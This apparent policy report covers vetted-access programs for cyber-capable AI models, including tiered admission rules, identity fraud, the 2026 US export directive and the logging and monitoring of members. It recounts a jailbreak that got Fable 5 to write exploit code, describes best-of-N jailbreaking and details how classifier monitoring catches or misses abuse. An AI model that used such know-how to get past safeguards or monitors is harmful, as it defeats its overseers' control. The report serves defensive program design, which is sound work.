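- **Affiliation:** their US partners set up companies with no employees or operations, so that the workers seemed to belong to legitimate businesses.
- **Location:** helpers in the United States kept hundreds of the employers' laptops in their homes and attached devices that let the workers control them from abroad.

Someone overseas used this scheme to get into a California defense contractor's files and steal export-controlled data. An AI operator that checks an applicant's ID, company registration and device could face the same combination.

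False identities are also easy to find in bulk. In a similar case, the Justice Department reported that one broker managed as many as 871 of them. An attacker who lost one account could use such a broker to apply again under another name.

KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to recognize scams, hired a North Korean fake IT worker as a software engineer in July 2024. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that the worker had passed four video interviews, a background check and reference checks. The worker used a valid but stolen identity, and the photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI.

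KnowBe4's security software detected suspicious activity on the worker's new laptop at 9:55 one evening. The worker blamed his router, said he couldn't take a call and then stopped answering. The security team cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. He couldn't have reached much anyway, since KnowBe4 keeps new staff away from its production systems.

The company was lucky that he loaded malware as soon as the laptop arrived. According to Sjouwerman, these workers normally do the job they were hired for and send much of their pay to North Korea. A patient attacker in an AI program could spend months on ordinary defensive work before misusing the model.

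Some identity checks are harder to fool than KnowBe4's. Anthropic asks applicants for a physical document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie. Someone who has bought only a name, birth date and Social Security number would struggle to pass, but an accomplice could pass using his own passport.

It also helps to compare evidence from different sources. In its review, KnowBe4 found inconsistent names in the worker's background check, and it now warns employers to be suspicious if a new hire wants a laptop sent somewhere other than home. An AI operator could check whether the person on the ID is the one credited with the flaws listed in the application. But honest applicants have mismatches too, because they marry, move, or publish under a pseudonym, so the operator should ask about a mismatch before rejecting someone for it.

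### What happens when attackers are rare

A check's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program, 10 of them are malicious, and a check catches 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It stops 8 attackers, admits 2 and rejects about 500 honest people, so only 1.6% of those it rejects are malicious.

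The check is still useful, because it cuts the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 4,700 members. But it refuses about 62 honest people for each attacker it stops. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of 10, it would refuse only about six honest people for each attacker stopped. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which number of malicious applicants is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either, since an attacker who behaves well looks like any other member.

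The US government has had this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's scientific review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, assuming the test was more accurate than the research supported.

| Screening method | Bad actors caught | Bad actors missed | Honest people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
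| Admission check in the example | 8 | 2 | About 500 |
| Polygraph on a strict setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Polygraph on a lenient setting | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The strict polygraph would wrongly fail 16% of honest employees, so the 5% in the admission example may be too low. Checks on documents and work records could be more or less accurate than a polygraph, and an operator won't know which until it measures how often its own checks are wrong. One way to do that is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of rejected applicants.

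The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. Agencies that use it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, and shouldn't punish anyone because of the test alone. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in a similar way when they have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive, but there is no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

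AI operators are in a better position because they can call a client, question an applicant about a past project, or ask a vendor who reported a flaw. Suppose reviewers investigate all 508 rejected applicants, clear 90% of the honest ones, and mistakenly clear one of the eight attackers. The program stops 7 attackers, admits 3, and refuses about 50 honest people instead of 500. At an hour per case, the investigations would take one reviewer about 13 weeks.

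That seems well worth admitting one more attacker to a low tier, though perhaps not to a tier that includes tools for attacking power grids. It works only if the reviewers look at new evidence, because they will probably make the same mistake if they examine the same stolen passport again.

The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. An AI operator would make the same error if it watched its members less closely because they had passed a strict check.

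### Ranking defenders by importance

An operator could ask who would do the most good with the model, as well as whether an applicant is safe to admit. IAPS, a think tank, proposed this in 2025. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarizes the idea as ranking defenders by how securely they can use AI and how much others depend on them.

The full proposal calls these two qualities maturity and criticality. Maturity covers an organization's security, its compliance with regulations, and whether it has the staff and systems to put the model to use. Criticality covers its market share, its number of users, and the essential services that rely on it. Applicants first have to meet a minimum standard, which includes no history of malicious behavior and a record of resolving security incidents. The proposal then gives priority to three groups:

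- **Keystone defenders** score high on both. They include the makers of major operating systems, cloud companies and large security vendors.
- **Low-maturity critical actors**, such as many energy companies, are essential but lack the staff to use the model well. The operator may do better to give it to the security firms that protect them.
- **Force multipliers** are less critical but can use the model quickly to help others. They include independent researchers and universities.

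An operator with few reviewers should probably read Microsoft's application before a small consultancy's, because Microsoft can protect more than a billion devices by fixing a flaw in Windows.

The main objection is that the ranking favors incumbents. Market share and user numbers measure size, and large companies can more easily pay for audits and compliance staff. A two-year-old security firm may have no record of resolving incidents because it hasn't had any. The firms that rank highest then get the best tools first, which helps them stay ahead. According to the proposal itself, tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access if the models suddenly became more dangerous.

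Size is also poor evidence of safety. A company with thousands of security staff has more people who could misuse or lose a login. According to the proposal, the largest defenders also already have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, so priority may make less difference to them than to a small team that has no other way to get access.

The operator should rank applicants by how critical their work is rather than by who employs them. Two volunteers who maintain a compression library used in thousands of products would then rank above a famous company that wants the model for an internal website. The operator should use this ranking to decide which applications to read first and who gets free credits or technical help, but eligibility should depend on the evidence about each applicant.

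### An admission rule for three tiers

The following rule is for a program with three tiers. The Analysis tier covers reading logs, studying malware, reviewing code and writing basic proofs of concept. The Exploit tier adds working exploits and penetration tests. The Critical tier adds automated multi-stage attacks and tests of systems such as power grids.

The hardest boundary to draw is between a basic proof of concept and an exploit. Saebo and colleagues had security experts rate proofs of concept on a four-level scale by how much work remained before someone could use them in an attack. They asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. With third-level proofs of concept, the models' combined successes rose from 25 to 35 of 48 attempts, and with top-level ones, they rose from 36 to 52 of 54.

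The researchers found that proofs of concept become much more useful to attackers between the second and third levels, so the Analysis tier should stop at the second. This would still give defenders something they lack, because five of the seven closed models in the main experiment refused every request for a proof of concept, including all 157 at the lower two levels. Some proofs of concept will end up on the wrong side of the line, since two experts disagreed about which side one belonged on in about 18% of comparisons.

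The Analysis tier is open to any adult and any organization. Each user must:

- **Show a physical ID and take a live photo.** This doesn't prove honesty, but it makes it harder to hold several accounts or return after expulsion.
- **Sign in with a physical security key.** Otherwise a thief could take over an account after its owner had passed every other check.
- **Describe the planned work in a few sentences.** The operator can compare later requests with the description.

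The least dangerous tier requires no employer, certificate or track record, since these requirements would mostly keep out newcomers. The operator should decide on each application within two days, because some applicants will be responding to an ongoing break-in.

The Exploit tier is open to organizations and individuals who meet the Analysis requirements and also provide:

- **A year of good conduct that outsiders can confirm.** This could be a series of privately reported flaws, regular security fixes or completed tests for clients. Any of these is enough, but a single reported flaw is not, since it is much easier to fake than a year of work.
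- **A reference whom the operator contacts independently.** An applicant can write a letter from an invented client, but can't easily control a real company's switchboard.
- **The name of every user, each of whom passes the Analysis checks.** More than 100 employers failed to spot the false North Korean workers, so an employer's word isn't enough.
- **The owner's permission before each test of someone else's system.** This prevents honest mistakes about scope, but it doesn't cover exploits that members write against their own test copies.

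The Critical tier is for organizations that have already used the Exploit tier. They must add:

- **A specific task that they tried and couldn't complete in the Exploit tier.** This keeps the group small, and it should apply to famous companies too.
- **Confirmation of the test directly from the system's owner.** A forged letter could otherwise lead to an attack on a hospital or a power company.
- **Background checks and employer-managed devices for each user.** These checks are slow and will wrongly exclude some people, which is easier to justify when one attacker could do so much damage.
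- **A new application after 90 days or at the end of the project, whichever comes first.** The need may have passed by then, and so may the owner's permission.

In every tier, when an applicant fails a check, a person reviews the application and asks for different evidence. If the reviewer finds a forged document, the operator rejects the applicant. If the reviewer is still unsure, the operator should admit the applicant to the Analysis tier and watch the account more closely, because an honest defender loses a lot by being kept out of that tier and an attacker gains fairly little from getting in. In the Exploit and Critical tiers, the operator should reject any applicant the reviewer is still unsure about.

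The reviewer shouldn't work in sales or know how much the applicant spends. OpenAI already tells customers that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, and hiding spending figures from reviewers would make that promise easier to keep.

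## Solo researchers and foreign applicants

Under the rule above, an individual with a good record could reach the Exploit tier, and only the Critical tier would be closed to people without an organization. The AI companies are stricter. Anthropic admits individuals only to its lowest tier, and OpenAI admits them to Red only as an exception. Foreign applicants also depend on governments. For two weeks in June 2026, the US government barred all foreign applicants from Anthropic's newest models unless it granted a license.

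### What outsiders find

The most useful figures on outside researchers come from bug bounties and predate capable AI models. In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner published *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, which covered about three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid 501 bounties and Mozilla paid 190, and each company spent a little under $600,000. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. First-time and repeat participants took part in Chrome's program about equally.

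*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, a 2017 study by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, analyzed 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly. This suggests that newcomers are useful because they may look in places the regulars have missed.

Neither study separates people who have no employer from those who hunt for bounties after work, so the browser figures probably overstate how much solo researchers found. Now that AI models find flaws in bulk, researchers without a good model probably account for a smaller share of discoveries than they did in 2013. But that decline would partly result from excluding them, so it is a poor reason to keep excluding them.

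Foreign researchers do much of this work. They reported flaws at the center of all three suspected MAPP leaks: Luigi Auriemma is Italian, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa is Vietnamese, and Orange Tsai, who reported one of the Exchange flaws, works in Taiwan.

### The case for admitting only organizations

An operator could give three reasons for limiting its upper tiers to organizations: employers supervise their staff, victims can sue a company, and company computers are better protected than personal ones.

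The insider cases give little reason to rely on employers' supervision. Each insider had an employer, and as far as the public record shows, no employer was the first to discover the breach. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits, was himself the supervisor. Jack Teixeira's superiors caught him with intelligence he didn't need but let him keep his network access.

Employers were more useful after someone had reported a problem. HackerOne, for example, could lock a laptop and interview its user. If a solo researcher's account starts scanning a hospital's network, the AI operator has no employer's security team to call, but it has its own records and can cut off access itself. Supervision by an employer may also deter some people from misuse, and those people would not appear in these cases.

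A lawsuit can recover money only from a defendant who has it, and an organization can be a shell company with no assets. Courts can also punish individuals directly, as they did with Williams. An operator that wants compensation for accidents can ask a solo researcher to carry liability insurance, although such policies generally don't cover deliberate crimes.

The argument about devices is stronger. A solo researcher may write exploits, study live malware and read her email on the same laptop, and nobody else checks whether she installs updates. An intruder who takes over that laptop can use whatever she gets from the model, and her physical login key won't help if she has already logged in. Managed devices do little to stop an insider like Williams, but they make attacks harder for outsiders. This is a good reason to control where a solo researcher works, which an operator can do without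 refusing her.

### What individuals add, and what they cost

Solo researchers choose their own targets, so they can examine a cheap home router or a neglected software library that thousands of products use. Testing firms mostly examine what clients pay them to examine. Solo researchers sometimes need access above the lowest tier to convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious.

Refusing an applicant doesn't keep powerful tools away from her, because she can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. CNBC reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*).

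The operator's strongest reply is that solo researchers take much longer to vet per user. Suppose checking an organization takes six hours, and checking each of its users takes another 20 minutes. Vetting a red team of 75 people then takes 31 hours, or about 25 minutes a person. Vetting a solo researcher takes more than six hours, because the operator has to verify her whole record to admit one user. In that time, it could have admitted about 15 members of the red team.

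That justifies a longer wait for solo applicants when reviewers are scarce, but not a permanent ban. At the Critical tier, the operator can reasonably admit only organizations, because a solo researcher has no critical infrastructure of her own, such as a power grid, to test. A power company that wants her help can add her to its own list of users.

### Burdens on honest applicants

Some researchers publish under a pseudonym because their governments prosecute people who find embarrassing flaws. An ID check confirms who such an applicant is, but not that the pseudonym's record belongs to her. The operator can check this privately by sending her a random code to post from the account that published her findings. Her name stays out of public view, but a dishonest reviewer could still leak it. The operator should therefore store names separately from members' conversations and let very few people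 see both.

OpenAI's individual applicants need a security key before their ID check. A $50 key is about a week's pay for someone who earns $200 a month. An operator could do the ID check first and supply the key to people who pass.

Requiring identity documents is a problem for refugees and stateless people, who may have no passport, and for anyone whose passport the checking company doesn't support. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people with unsupported passports. A university or notary could check these applicants in person, though a forger might fool or bribe the person checking.

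Operators should judge past convictions case by case. In 2017 Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak by registering a web address that the malware tried to contact. Two years later, he pleaded guilty in a US court to charges over banking malware he had worked on years earlier. A rule excluding anyone with a conviction would have let him join when he stopped WannaCry, even though he still had that work to hide, and kept him out once he had pleaded guilty. An operator should ask how serious and how recent an offense was, as clearance adjudicators do, and let the applicant explain what has changed.

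Programs can easily confuse a foreign applicant's citizenship with their exposure to a government's demands. An Iranian engineer who has lived in Berlin for 20 years may be harder for the Iranian government to pressure than an American in Shanghai is for the Chinese government. Sanctions law may force an operator to exclude some countries, but the operator can at least show applicants a list of them before they pay for anything.

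### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order described the testing as voluntary. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that it also asked companies to choose early-access partners together with the government.

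A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Project Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June because he was worried about jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, with a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026).

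That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Lutnick used export-control law, which can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export." The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, it is debatable whether existing law clearly supports such controls.

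Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government gave a security reason for the export controls and also blamed Anthropic's conduct. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter warned that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

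Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak was narrow. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law.

Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models don't pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

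This is good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm. It doesn't rule out a broader one, which Anthropic expected someone to find eventually. But the jailbreak was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Glasswing members already had a version with fewer safeguards, so Amazon's finding gave the government no new reason to distrust the foreigners among them.

### Who got onto the approved lists

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organizations as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

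Fable 5 stayed off, although it had stronger safeguards. This makes sense because a few known organizations are much easier to watch than the general public.

Under the annex, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, but an Indian researcher working alone could not, however good her record was.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were about 20 and that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default," because it keeps the best tools from defenders and partners abroad.

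The government soon lifted these restrictions but kept a role in deciding who gets access:

- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.
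- **8 July:** The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Quartz (2026) reports that a Commerce Department center had evaluated it.
- **Mid-July:** CNBC reported, citing an anonymous source, that a new government program called Gold Eagle would decide which companies could use new models. A White House official said that the companies made those decisions themselves.
- **August:** The administration finished its framework for reviewing models but didn't publish it. By then roughly 100 organizations had approved access, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported.
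- **September:** The framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies badly wanted to become "trusted partners," and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the program.

Anthropic's October tiers reopened a public route for applicants, but the company still vets members of the top tier together with the government.

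### What the critics want

Many critics accept that the government should review dangerous models but object to how it chose who could use them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, described the selection as "No law. No process. No oversight." In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the export controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

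De Mooy points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its testing methods classified. She wants the criteria for the approved list to be public, and she wants developers to get written reasons and a way to appeal.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. It cites no evidence that this has happened and concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But outsiders can't rule out such favoritism as long as the criteria and the list are secret.

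The directive damaged trust among allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch." Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the directive treated allies as adversaries. He was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden leaks appeared, and he expects the directive to prompt a lasting search for alternatives to American technology, as the leaks did.

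The government has a better case for keeping its tests secret than for keeping its list of partners secret. An attacker who learns exactly how officials test a model may be able to prepare for it. But Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from a red team, and an attacker who reads those requirements still has to produce the evidence.

Publishing the criteria wouldn't necessarily help solo researchers gain access. In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees call for public eligibility rules and a transparent application process, with priority for organizations whose disruption would harm the country or whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings. A solo researcher could at least use the public rules to see why she was ineligible.

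### What nationality says about risk

A ban on foreigners would have stopped one of the known insiders. Williams is Australian, so the ban would have kept him away from Trenchant's tools, but it would also have excluded any honest Australians in the company's Sydney office. It would not have stopped the three incident responders who joined the BlackCat gang, because they were American. The North Korean IT workers used stolen American identities, so they would have passed a simple nationality check.

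Governments have made a similar mistake before. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a 2013 change that extended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, to software for breaking into computers. Researchers, bounty platforms and vendors objected because the change made it harder to share information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the participating countries later narrowed it.

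Microsoft's rule for its early-warning partners is a better guide because it depends on the laws a company is subject to. Such laws pose a greater danger with an AI model, because a government could force a member to request new exploits as well as hand over her findings. An operator could reasonably limit a member subject to such laws to the Analysis tier, or supervise her exploit work more closely. It shouldn't apply the same limit to a researcher in Hamburg just because she isn't American.

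### Ways to let more people in

Known researchers could vouch for applicants, as members of linux-distros do. An AI operator should ask for two members with no financial tie to the applicant or each other, so that one dishonest member couldn't bring in an accomplice alone. It should also let each member vouch for at most two people a year. If a newcomer misuses the model, the members who vouched for them should lose the right to vouch for a year. They should keep their own access unless they knew what was planned, because few would vouch for anyone if they risked losing it. Vouching favors the well connected, so it should be an optional way to support an application.

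A university or software foundation could sponsor a solo researcher by lending her a managed laptop, naming someone for the operator to call, and agreeing to report problems. This would supply most of what an employer does. But she could lose her access if she finds an embarrassing flaw in her sponsor's own systems, so the operator should let her change sponsors without reapplying.

The operator could have a solo researcher work in a hosted workspace, a virtual desktop on the operator's machines. She would load the software she wanted to test, and the model would write exploits and run them against copies of it that had no internet access. She could export a written report after an automatic check, but a person would have to approve the release of exploit code.

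An isolated workspace deals directly with weak personal devices and makes stealing an exploit slower, though a researcher could still photograph the screen. It wouldn't suit someone testing a physical device, and it would leave the researcher's findings about unpatched vulnerabilities with the operator. The isolation could also fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. A workspace wouldn't have satisfied the June directive either, because a foreigner using it would still have had access to the model.

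A newcomer could use the Analysis tier to complete the year of good conduct that the Exploit tier requires. After six months, the operator could allow her a few exploit tasks a month in the hosted workspace if the owners of several products confirm that she reported real flaws privately.

That reward would probably appeal to honest researchers. Omer Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 bounty hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) and found that money and learning were the most important benefits, while reputation was one of the least important. Better tools help researchers earn money and learn. The operator should still keep some limits after the trial, in case a patient attacker has waited it out.

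An operator should publish its refusal rate for each tier, separately for solo researchers and organizations, and by country where the numbers are large enough. These rates can mislead because one group may contain more unsuitable applicants. The random checks on refusals proposed earlier would show whether it does.

Suppose an operator refuses 400 of 1,000 solo applicants and 100 of 1,000 organizations. It then investigates 50 refusals from each group and finds that it should have admitted 30 of the solo researchers and 10 of the organizations. That suggests it wrongly refused about 240 solo researchers and 20 organizations. It refuses solo researchers four times as often as organizations but, by this estimate, wrongly refuses them 12 times as often.

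## Logging and monitoring members

Admission checks can't catch every attacker or predict which honest members will later turn dishonest, so an operator has to keep records of what members do. These records can also help a wrongly suspected member by showing that she did only the work she had described.

AI developers face a similar problem with the outside experts who test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the views of 39 specialists. It recommends that developers and testers log and review sessions, that developers look for suspicious patterns across queries, and that logins expire automatically.

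### What to record

The log below applies those ideas to a vetted-access program. It uses short names for the five ways a program can fail: false identity, insider misuse, leaked access, an agent out of scope, and a defender shut out.

| Record | What it can reveal | Failures it helps detect | Who may read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified person | One ID behind several accounts | False identity | Identity team | Membership plus two years |
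| Credential | One key in use in two places | Leaked access | Account-security team | One year |
| Device | Several "members" on one laptop | False identity, leaked access | Account-security team | One year |
| Network address | Logins from unexpected places | False identity, leaked access | Account-security team | One year |
| Tier | Requests beyond the approved work | Insider misuse, defender shut out | Any reviewer | One year |
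| Declared engagement and scope | Targets that nobody authorized, or permission for work that looks alarming | Insider misuse, agent out of scope, defender shut out | Reviewer assigned to the case | One year after the job ends |
| Prompts | What the member asked for | False identity, insider misuse, leaked access | Reviewer assigned to the case, after a flag | 30 days |
| Outputs | Which exploits the member received | Insider misuse, leaked access | Reviewer assigned to the case, after a flag | 30 days |
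| Tool actions | Commands the agent ran and systems it contacted | Agent out of scope, insider misuse | Reviewer assigned to the case, after a flag | 30 days |
| Blocks and reviewers' decisions | Legitimate work that the safeguards stopped | Defender shut out | Appeals reviewer | One year |

Prompts, outputs and tool actions hold the most sensitive material, so the operator should delete them first. Keeping them for thirty days would have covered the two weeks in which a Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview, but not the full 80 days in which HackerOne's dishonest employee had access. Account records reveal much less about a client's secrets, and keeping them for a year would help in investigating slower thefts. If a flag leads to an investigation, the operator should keep the related sessions until the investigation ends.

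The operator could also keep a hash of every exploit the model writes. If the same code turns up in an attack a year later, the operator could use the hash to identify the member who received it, even after deleting the code itself. Changing a single character would prevent a match, so this works only against careless thieves. The marked copies that software vendors can send to their partners have the same limitation.

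Logs of tool actions show only part of what a member does. Anthropic's shell tool, for example, runs commands in the customer's own environment, according to the company's *API and data retention*. The operator can log the commands the model requested and the results that came back, but these records, like those from Synack's gateway, miss attacks that a member launches from another machine.

### From an automated flag to a human reader

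Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to recognize particular violations. These classifiers can catch a request for ransomware but may miss an attack that someone spreads over many requests.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A single odd prompt is weak evidence of an attack, but 300 in an hour are hard to explain innocently. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar case from OpenAI, in which each conversation looks like ordinary research but together they suggest an attack. A second system therefore has to search stored sessions for patterns.

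Suppose a member has declared a test of a regional bank. On Monday he asks how a remote-login product checks passwords, on Tuesday for an exploit for it, and on Wednesday for a script that runs the exploit against 200 addresses. The system links the three sessions and opens a case. A reviewer sees the flagged passages, the member's tier and the declared scope, but not his name or the rest of his work that month.

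If all 200 addresses belong to the bank, the reviewer closes the case. If any don't, she can ask the member about those or request more of his history, giving a reason that the system records. Whether to cut off his access in the meantime is a separate decision.

Anthropic describes a process with similar limits. By default, its staff can't read the conversations it retains under this policy. A flag can give a small set of approved reviewers controlled access, and every use of that access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't suppress or alter. The log would help only if someone who isn't a reviewer reads it. HackerOne's access records, for example, didn't help until a customer's call prompted someone to check them.

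### A thousand false alarms

Suppose members run a million sessions in a month, where a session is one conversation or one run of an agent, and 100 of the sessions are abusive. A classifier catches 95% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- **True alarms:** 100 × 0.95 = 95
- **False alarms:** 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers get about 1,095 alarms a month, of which fewer than 9% are real. At 15 minutes each, these would take one person about seven weeks to review. Checking the false alarms would mean looking at about 1,000 honest sessions, any of which might contain a client's secrets.

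Counting flags per member makes false alarms much more manageable. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 members with 100 sessions each, and ten of those members are attackers who each run ten abusive sessions. The operator opens a case when a member collects three flags in a month. Each attacker can expect nine or ten flags, so all ten will almost certainly reach three. An honest member can expect 0.1 flags and, if false alarms are random, has about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more. One or two of the 9,990 honest members would therefore be flagged often enough to open a case, and reviewers would have about 12 cases, most of them real.

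But a tester who writes exploits all day will set off far more false alarms than a colleague who reads logs. Suppose 100 honest testers produce half of the false alarms, or five each on average. About 88 of them would reach three flags, so reviewers would have 98 cases, including the ten attackers. That is far fewer cases, but about nine in ten of the people under suspicion would still be innocent.

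A different kind of evidence would help more than another flag from the same classifier. Suppose eight of the ten attackers, but only four of the 88 honest testers, had also aimed at targets outside their declared scope. Reviewers who started with those 12 members would find eight of the attackers. A member can lie about their scope, but their later requests then have to match the lie. A key in use on two continents is also good evidence, because legitimate exploit work doesn't explain it.

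Counting flags works badly against a member who needs only one session to do harm. If the 100 abusive sessions came from 100 different members, hardly any would reach three flags. The operator should still review a single flag if the request is dangerous enough, such as one to attack a named hospital.

### Why members object to the logs

A month of a penetration tester's sessions may include a map of her client's network, passwords she found there and an exploit for a flaw that nobody has patched. Her contract probably requires her to keep all of this secret. The program's operator wants a copy, which it would store with similar material from hundreds of other testers. The logs would be a tempting target for outside spies and for the operator's own staff.

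A court may also prevent an operator from deleting logs when it promised to. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes a court order that made the company keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. The obligation ended in September 2025, but a month later the newspaper was still demanding that OpenAI keep some user data dating from April to September.

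Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a regulated company that gives its data to a new vendor may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. At some companies, rules also limit who may read legal files or drug-safety reports, so an AI company's reviewer can't simply open them.

### Mandatory retention and its exemptions

By default, both companies keep prompts and outputs from their strongest models for about 30 days. OpenAI stores them in abuse-monitoring logs, along with data such as classifier results. The companies differ mainly in how they treat customers that want zero data retention.

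Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its Mythos-class models since June 2026, and it requires data retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to adopt the rule, which makes its security argument more credible.

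Anthropic's *Covered Models* nevertheless exempts some organizations temporarily from data retention on its strongest public models, as a transition to a system that stores the data elsewhere. These organizations can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without retention, as long as the work is internal.

Anthropic still screens these members' requests as they arrive, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under zero retention. But it can't go back to sessions that looked harmless at the time, which it says it needs to do to find patient attackers. The exemptions exist because customers have privacy and regulatory obligations. A bank with strict regulators may well have good controls, but its obligations don't make an individual employee less likely to misuse the model.

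Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Anthropic's models, doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the program normally requires. On Bedrock, Anthropic therefore admits only organizations with a retention exemption for now, and these are among the members whose past sessions are hardest to check.

### Keeping the records with the customer

Both companies have designed a way to look for patterns across sessions without letting their own staff read the contents. They differ in who learns about a flag:

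| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who gets the flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its type and severity |
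| Who can read the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

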